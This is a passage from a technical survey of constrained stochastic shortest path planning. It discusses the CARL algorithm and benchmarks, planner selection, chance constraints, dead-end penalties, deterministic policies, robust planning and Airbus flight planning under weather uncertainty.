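The open question makes little practical difference, since h-roc takes less computation and has matched h-pom in tests. For ordinary SSPs, other heuristics now outperform both. In the 2023 experiments, a planner with h-roc solved 92 of 180 tasks, while the best alternatives solved 114. These use pattern databases, tables of exact costs for projections onto several variables at once.

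### CARL and the price of a bound

CARL, which Schmalz and Trevizan published in 2025, replaces most of the unguided LP solving in i-dual and i2-dual with a series of ordinary SSPs, for which guided search works well:

1. Put a price λⱼ on each secondary cost, starting at zero.
2. Solve the SSP in which an action costs C₀ + Σ λⱼ · Cⱼ.
3. Compare the secondary costs of the resulting policy with the bounds, adjust the prices, and solve again.
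4. When the prices are right, find all the policies that tie for best and mix them so that the bounds hold.

The prices are the weights λⱼ of the value-function program described earlier, and CARL judges them by the same objective, the lowest priced cost minus the price of the full allowance:

L(λ) = min over policies of [ C₀ + Σ λⱼ · (Cⱼ − uⱼ) ].

For any policy within the bounds, every Cⱼ − uⱼ is zero or negative, so L(λ) never exceeds the optimal cost of the bounded problem. By LP duality, the two are equal at the best λ. CARL therefore searches for the λ that maximizes L.

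For the courier, with a price of λ minutes per incident of damage,

L(λ) = min(4 + 0.10λ, 10) − 0.04λ.

At λ = 0, the bridge is best and exceeds the limit by 0.06, so L rises from 4 with slope 0.06. At λ = 100, L is 6 and has slope −0.04, because the detour is best and stays 0.04 below the limit. The two lines cross at λ = 60, where L = 7.6, and CARL tries that value next. The bridge and the detour tie there, and no other λ gives a higher L.

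An ordinary SSP planner would stop here and return one of the two tied policies, because it needs accurate costs only for the policy it returns. CARL makes the planner continue until the costs are accurate for every tied policy. It then solves a small system of linear equations and inequalities for the counts of the tied actions, in which any secondary cost with a positive price must meet its bound exactly. For the courier, this again gives 0.8 bridge tries and 0.6 detours. The system excludes the ridge because it does not tie with the others.

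CARL solves its SSPs with CG-iLAO*, the planner that skips actions whose estimated costs look too high. In the 2026 journal version, Schmalz and Trevizan report that CG-iLAO* is on average 2.8 times as fast as iLAO* and 3.7 times as fast as LRTDP, two standard search algorithms for SSPs. CG-iLAO* also suits CARL because successive SSPs differ only in their action costs, so it can keep its old cost estimates, track which ones a change has affected, and repair those.

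With several bounds, CARL adjusts one price at a time, and this can fail. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example with three actions that each lead straight to the goal:

| Action | Primary cost | Secondary cost 1 (limit 1) | Secondary cost 2 (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | 11 |

At prices of zero, L is 1. Raising either price alone lowers L, because it reduces the price-adjusted total for the action that avoids that cost. Raising both to 2 gives L = 10, the true optimum. CARL can detect such a failure because the policy it extracts costs more than L. It then switches to a slower method that adjusts all the prices together and always converges.

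CARL stops when the remaining errors in its costs and prices fall within set tolerances, so its guarantee of optimality also requires those tolerances to approach zero. Schmalz and Trevizan consider a tolerance of 0.0001 usually good enough, but for any fixed tolerance one can construct a problem on which the result is arbitrarily bad. Running CARL again with tighter tolerances can provide a firm limit on the error.

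### The 2025 experiments

CARL with h-roc solved 1,264 of 1,290 instances (43 problems with 30 instances each) within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The next best planner, i-dual with constrained h-roc, solved 808, according to Schmalz and Trevizan's conference talk. On problems where every planner solved every instance, CARL was on average ten times as fast as its strongest competitor. In search and rescue on a four-by-four grid, with three quarters of the cells uncertain and the survivor four cells away, CARL solved all 30 instances in about 40 seconds each, while no earlier planner solved more than 9.

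All 26 of CARL's failures were elevator problems, which have four to eight bounds, two for each passenger. With one elevator, CARL solved 106 of 120 instances and i-dual solved all of them. In some of CARL's failures here, adjusting one Lagrange multiplier at a time failed and the fallback method ran out of time. In others, the SSPs themselves were too hard. With two elevators, the state space is larger, and CARL solved 78 of 90 instances while i-dual solved about a third.

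In parc printer, CARL solved every instance but was slow when the limit on jams was tight. The table gives average times in seconds with at most one use of the reliable finisher. Where there was a choice of two heuristics, it gives the time for the faster one.

| Limit on expected jams | CARL | i-dual | i2-dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 271 | 103 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 601 | none solved | 65 |
| 0.4 | 564 | none solved | 802 (3 runs) |
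| 0.6 | 255 | none solved | none solved |
| 1.0 | 208 | none solved | none solved |

CARL's heuristics account for the prices but not the bounds, so when the bounds are tight, the search explores many policies that violate them. i2-dual's estimates, by contrast, become less informative as the bounds loosen. Giving CARL the constrained h-roc cut the time in the top row to 1.5 seconds, but that heuristic is inadmissible for the priced SSPs because their best policies may break the bounds. For the courier at a price of zero, it gives 7.6 minutes, which is above the best priced cost of 4.

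The benchmarks may overstate CARL's performance because few of their bounds affected the primary cost. CARL needed an average of 6.7 SSPs per solved instance, and on average fewer than one Lagrange multiplier ended above zero. A multiplier of zero means that relaxing the bound slightly would not reduce the primary cost. In the constrained triangle tireworld, nearly all the multipliers were zero. Those problems do not explain CARL's lead, since i-dual with constrained h-roc also solved all of them. However, no solved instance in any domain had more than two positive multipliers. Schmalz and Trevizan themselves warn that adjusting one multiplier at a time may not scale to many bounds.

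### Which algorithm to use

These results suggest the following choices:

| Problem | Planner |
|---|---|
| No bounds | CG-iLAO* |
| One bound, or several of which only one or two matter | CARL with h-roc or lm-cut |
| Bounds that rule out most policies | i2-dual |
| Many bounds that matter, few states | i-dual with lm-cut, or the full LP |
| Many bounds that matter, many states | CARL, with a risk of running out of time |

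For small problems with many bounds, lm-cut is a safer choice than constrained h-roc. i-dual solved all the one-elevator instances with either heuristic, and lm-cut avoids the problem of applying the full bound at every state.

A user can find out which row applies by first solving a few ordinary SSPs. Minimising the primary cost alone may give a policy that already meets all the bounds, and then no further work is needed. Minimising each secondary cost alone gives the lowest value any policy can achieve for that cost. If that value is above the bound, the problem has no solution. If it is only just below, i2-dual is worth trying before CARL. How close the value must be for this to hold depends on the problem. In parc printer, where the lowest possible number of expected jams is zero, CARL overtook i2-dual at a limit somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

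## Checking what the bound guarantees when the policy runs

Whichever planner the user picks, its policy keeps each secondary cost within its bound on average, as measured from the start. Partway through a run, the expected remaining cost can exceed that bound. The courier robot's best policy takes the bridge with probability 4/7, which gives 0.04 expected incidents of damage before the robot sets out. That number falls to zero if the robot chooses the detour, but rises to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07 if it chooses the bridge, because half of the crossings fail and put it back at the start. The average over both choices is still 0.04, so the policy is working as intended even when a robot about to cross the bridge is over the limit.

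This makes it hard to replan during a run. If the operator subtracts the 0.05 already risked from the allowance of 0.04, the result is negative and no policy can satisfy the constraint. Planning again with the full 0.04 gives the courier the same policy as before, but in a problem with several stages, the renewed allowances can add up to more than the original limit. Trevizan and colleagues left a version of i-dual with guarantees during execution to future work.

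### From the average to a single run

Markov's inequality gives a general guarantee for single runs. If a cost is never negative and its expected value is at most u, the probability that a run costs t or more is at most u/t. The courier's damage is counted in whole incidents, so the probability of any damage is at most 0.04/1 = 0.04. The actual probability is 0.039.

The inequality is much weaker for something like a battery. If a battery holds 100 units and the user limits expected consumption to 80, the inequality allows up to 80% of runs to need the whole battery or more. To lower that figure to 1%, the user would have to limit expected consumption to 1 unit. The true risk is usually far lower than the inequality allows, but the user has to calculate or simulate it for the particular policy.

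Limiting every run would be safer, but Trevizan and colleagues point out that it would leave most problems without a solution. A policy that can return to an earlier state may do so any number of times, so a run always has some chance of exceeding any given number of steps. In general, only policies without loops can meet such a limit.

Some planners do accept this restriction. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* concerns partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which agents cannot fully observe their state, and its constraints must hold on every run. In a C-SSP, the user can get a similar effect by including the remaining fuel in the state, so that actions needing more fuel than is left become unavailable. However, with 100 fuel levels, the problem has up to 100 times as many states.

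### Limits on the probability of a violation

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, which is often what people mean by acceptable risk. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, gave a search algorithm for chance-constrained problems with partial observation that finds the best deterministic policy over a fixed number of steps. Besides the usual heuristic for the objective, it uses an admissible heuristic for future risk, which lets it discard branches as soon as they are certain to be too risky. They tested it on restoring power after a fault and on autonomous science missions.

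Chance constraints and bounds on averages are equivalent when a violation ends the run, because a violation can then happen at most once and the expected number of violations equals the probability of one. Trevizan and colleagues note that i-dual can handle this case. When runs continue after a violation, the planner can add a flag to the state to record whether one has occurred, and count only the first.

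The choice changes what the courier does:

| Limit | Expected minutes | Expected damage | Chance of any damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage at most 0.04 | 7.60 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Chance of any damage at most 0.04 | 7.48 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| No damage on any run | 10.00 | 0 | 0 |

The chance constraint saves a little time but risks further damage to the parcel. After the first incident, more damage no longer counts, so the best policy always takes the bridge from then on. A chance constraint suits harms that are total, such as a crash, while a bound on the average suits harms that accumulate.

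Chance constraints are also harder to plan with. Ayton and Williams (2018) explain in *Vulcan* that the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. Earlier algorithms therefore needed strong heuristics or could handle only relatively small problems, with up to millions of states.

Temporal logic can express requirements on the course of a run, such as "with probability at least 0.99, the robot never crosses the bridge again after damaging the parcel". Such problems partly motivated i-dual, and Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan extended the method to them in 2018. The planner has to record each run's progress towards satisfying or breaking each formula, so the number of states grows with the number and complexity of the formulas.

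### Penalties for dead ends

A run that gets stuck never reaches the goal, so its cost has no natural end point. i-dual ends such a run with a fixed penalty, which the user chooses separately for each cost. In the 2016 experiments, every penalty was 1,000.

Penalties on secondary costs count towards the bounds. With a bound of 0.04 on damage and a penalty of 1,000, the probability of a dead end can be at most 0.04/1,000 = 0.00004, even if the policy causes no other damage. The user may have meant to limit scratches to the parcel, but the bound also strictly limits the probability of losing the robot. The limit on dead ends can also be too loose. With a fuel bound of 100 and the same penalty, the fuel constraint would allow a dead end on up to a tenth of runs.

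Suppose that each bridge crossing has a 0.001 chance of dropping the courier into the river for good. At a penalty of 1,000, each try adds 0.05 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.05 to the expected damage. The damage limit then allows only 0.038 tries on average, and the expected time rises to about 9.9 minutes. With the same bridge and damage limit, a penalty of 10 allows 0.67 tries on average, and the expected time is about 8.0 minutes.

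A low penalty on the primary cost can lead the planner to give up when it could still reach the goal, because it may give up in any state by incurring the penalties. If the penalty for giving up were 8 minutes and no damage, the courier would abandon the delivery rather than take the 10-minute detour.

In 2016, Trevizan and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no penalties, in which the planner solves two C-SSPs in turn. The first finds the highest probability of reaching the goal that the bounds allow, and the second finds the lowest primary cost among policies that achieve that probability. In 2017, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux developed the same order of priorities into a criterion called "min-cost given max-prob". The drawback is that success takes absolute priority, so a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9901 is preferred to one that succeeds with probability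 0.99, even if it takes ten times as long.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, criticise both approaches because neither gives the operator direct control over the trade-off between safety and cost. Their example has two routes. The safe one always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. The risky one reaches it with probability 0.4, at a cost of 25, and otherwise hits a dead end after a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10, the risky route has an expected cost of

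0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

The planner therefore chooses a route that fails more often and has a higher cost when it succeeds, because its failures have a low cost. Any penalty above about 11.7 reverses the choice in this example, but the right figure differs from problem to problem. Adding a minimum success probability guarantees that level of safety, as Roche and colleagues acknowledge, but the planner still favours low-cost failures among the policies that remain.

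In their alternative, the operator chooses a minimum probability of success, and the planner minimises the average cost of successful runs only. This average is the expected cost from successful runs divided by the probability of success, so it is no longer linear in the occupation measure. The best action can also depend on how much cost the run has already accumulated.

One of their examples has a slow action that costs 5, reaches the goal with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A quick action costs 1, reaches the goal with probability 0.6, and otherwise leads to a dead end. If the required probability of success is 0.64, the best policy tries the slow action once and then switches to the quick one. Its successful runs cost 5.8 on average. For a policy that chooses between the actions with the same probabilities on every visit, that average is at least 6.1.

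To find such policies, the planner adds the accumulated cost to the state. This requires whole-number costs and a fixed budget, and it makes the problem much larger, with the largest test problem growing from 3,300 states to 1.5 million. The new algorithm still solved every instance in under 5 seconds, while the LP it was compared with took up to 51 seconds.

The tests covered 16 problems, nine with cars that may get flat tyres and seven with a river that may sweep the agent over a waterfall. Roche and colleagues measured how much each method reduced the average cost of successful runs, relative to a planner that puts success first. The comparison LP had a dead-end penalty and a minimum success probability. It represents the same type of model as i-dual but was not i-dual itself.

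| Problems | Average reduction, LP with penalty | Average reduction, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 0–7% | 10–23% |
| River | 0–40% | 23–50% |

In one tyre problem, the LP with a penalty of 100 returned a policy that was certain to succeed, however low the required probability. With a penalty of 50, it returned a policy that succeeded with probability of about 0.94 when the operator had asked for only 0.15.

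The comparison favours the new method because neither of the other methods minimises the cost of successful runs. Roche and colleagues accept this, but argue that their measure is the right one when a failed run is worthless, as when a firefighting drone crashes after 10 seconds and does nothing to put out the fire.

Oddly, their measure can also favor a failure over a slow success, because a slow success raises the average while a failure leaves it unchanged. In the algorithm, a successful run of cost C counts as C − Λ, where Λ is a threshold that the search adjusts, and a failed run counts as zero. Once a run has cost more than Λ, failing therefore gives a lower, and so better, value than succeeding. The required probability of success limits how often runs can fail, but the operator of an expensive drone would also want to assign a cost to the crash.

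### Policies that do not randomise

The best policy within the bounds may have to choose actions at random, which is hard to accept in some settings. In their 2024 paper on deterministic policies, Schmalz and Trevizan mention aviation rules that may not permit it, ethical problems in medicine, and the difficulty of coordinating several agents that each act at random. Random decisions are also harder to explain or hold someone accountable for.

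For the courier, the best deterministic policy is to take the detour every time, so ruling out randomness raises the expected time from 7.6 minutes to 10. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example where the user also gets something in return. There are three ways to travel, with limits of 5 on both fuel and time:

| Option | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
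| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Slow with probability 0.6, otherwise fast | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5 |

The mixture has the lowest expected cost and meets both limits on average, but every trip breaks one of them. The medium option has a cost of 7 and keeps every trip within both limits, but only because these actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, even a deterministic policy can exceed a limit on a particular run.

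Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The averaging that made the LP easy no longer works, because the average of two deterministic policies is usually a stochastic one. The standard approach gives each action in each state a yes-or-no variable Δ(s, a), allows at most one yes per state, and requires

x(s, a) ≤ M · Δ(s, a).

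An action that the policy does not choose has a count of zero. The constant M must be at least as large as any count in the best policy. If M is too small, the program may exclude that policy or appear to have no solution. If M is far too large, rounding errors can give small positive counts to actions that the policy does not choose.

A safe value of M is hard to find because a policy with loops may repeat an action many times. Schmalz and Trevizan proved that (1/p)ⁿ is always large enough, where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability and n is the number of non-goal states, and that some problems need a value this large. With p = 0.5 and 100 non-goal states, that is about 10³⁰. One of their practical methods starts with a small M, increases it until a solution appears, and then uses that solution's cost to calculate a safe value. This method never stops if the problem has no solution.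 The other avoids M by having the solver directly enforce that at most one count per state is non-zero.

Their planner, i2-dual-det, adds these restrictions to i2-dual. To save time, it can enforce them only near the end of the search. The main competing algorithm, published by Hong and Williams in 2023, gives each secondary cost a weight, as CARL does, and then goes through deterministic policies in order of weighted total cost until it can prove that one is the best.

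Neither planner was better on every problem. On printer problems with tight limits on both jams and use of the reliable finishing component, i2-dual-det solved all 30 instances in about 17 seconds each, while the other planner solved none in 30 minutes. On the larger search-and-rescue grid with the original fuel limit, the other planner solved all 30 instances and the better version of i2-dual-det solved 5. The other planner does well when some set of penalty weights leads directly to a good policy within the bounds, and badly when it has to search through many policies that violate them.

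### Errors in the model

All these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities and costs are correct. An optimal policy is especially sensitive to errors because it often uses the whole allowance. If a bridge crossing damages the parcel with probability 0.06 instead of 0.05, the courier's expected damage is 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048, which exceeds the limit. If the damage figure is right but crossings succeed only 40% of the time, the robot makes more attempts and the expected damage rises to 0.043.

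The simplest precaution is to plan with pessimistic figures. If the plan is computed with a damage probability of 0.06, the courier takes the bridge half the time. The trip then takes 8.0 minutes on average, and the policy stays within the limit as long as the true probability is 0.06 or lower. In larger problems, it may be unclear whether a higher or lower figure is the pessimistic one, since an error that makes one route look worse makes another look better.

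Robust planning means finding one policy that works in every model on a list. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, combine a logic solver with a program that calculates policy values. The solver fixes part of a policy, and the program calculates the best value that any completion could reach. If that value is too low, the solver rules out all the completions at once. Once the method has a complete candidate, it searches for a model in which the candidate fails, and tries again if it finds one.

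In one test, an agent had to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid without knowing which of the possible layouts it was in. The method found a policy that fits in a decision tree with five nodes. The agent slips to the left 10% of the time, and the policy uses these slips to make it spiral over the whole grid. An earlier algorithm had failed to find a policy that worked for every layout, even though its developers knew one existed.

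Robustness makes planning much harder. Heck and colleagues solved 43 of 82 robust planning problems within 30 minutes each. When they also required the policy to fit in a small decision tree, they solved 77 of 112, compared with 24 for a single large logic program. Their method considers deterministic policies and checks whether one value reaches a threshold, whereas a C-SSP planner minimises a primary cost under several bounds. The guarantee covers only the models on the list.

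### Flight planning with Airbus

Bounds on averages, random policies and model errors all mattered when the Canberra group and Airbus planned flights under uncertain weather. In *Optimal and Heuristic Approaches for Constrained Flight Planning under Weather Uncertainty* (2020), Geißer, Povéda and colleagues minimised expected fuel use with two kinds of bound. One required the expected arrival time to fall within a window, and the other limited the expected share of the distance flown through convective areas, where thunderstorms form. Schmalz and Trevizan still used this study as their "posterchild example" of a C-SSP in a 2025 talk.

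The test set had nine pairs of cities (three each for short, medium and long flights) and three days in June 2018 when weather was the main cause of air traffic delays. Each day had ten forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, all treated as equally likely. A detailed aircraft model supplied fuel use and flight times.

Geißer and colleagues bounded averages because a limit on every flight would be too pessimistic. Such a limit would require a transcontinental flight to carry enough fuel for the extremely rare case of strong headwinds all the way, which is more than the aircraft can hold.

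The existing planners did not fit the problem because i2-dual needs states described by variables, and the aircraft model was a black box, while i-dual needs a useful lower bound for each cost, and nobody had one for distance flown through storms. The new algorithm keeps a pool of deterministic policies and uses an LP to find the best mixture within the bounds. It then solves an ordinary SSP with adjusted costs to find another policy worth adding, and stops when no such policy exists.

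Since regulations did not allow random choices, the planner looked for the lowest-cost policy in the pool that met the bounds on its own. With arrival windows, there sometimes wasn't one. Mixing a policy that always arrives too early with one that always arrives too late can give an acceptable average arrival time, even though neither policy is acceptable alone. Most of the misses were under 20 seconds, and the largest listed was 101 seconds, on a flight of more than 15 hours from Dubai to Houston. A simpler method, which chose the route first and then the altitude and speed, never missed the window but burned up to 5 tonnes more fuel.

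The extra fuel needed to avoid randomness varied widely. A stochastic policy would have saved more than 2 tonnes of fuel in 9 of the 27 arrival-time problems, mostly long flights, and less than 20 kg in another 9.

Geißer and colleagues tried six storm limits between 1% and 25% of the distance, which gave 162 problems. The planner proved that 28 had no solution. On the other 134, its policies almost always used less fuel than those of two simpler methods, usually by less than a tonne. All three methods met the limit on 130 of these problems, with an extra percentage point of tolerance for errors in the simplified model.

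The planner ignored the aircraft's changing mass, its speed and the time because the full model was too slow to search. The policies were then simulated with the full model. The resulting errors were small with about 20 waypoints per flight, but on graphs with more than 1,000 waypoints the policies often broke the limits in the full simulation. The simulations also used the same ten forecasts as the planning, so they do not measure how often a flight would have broken a limit in the actual weather.
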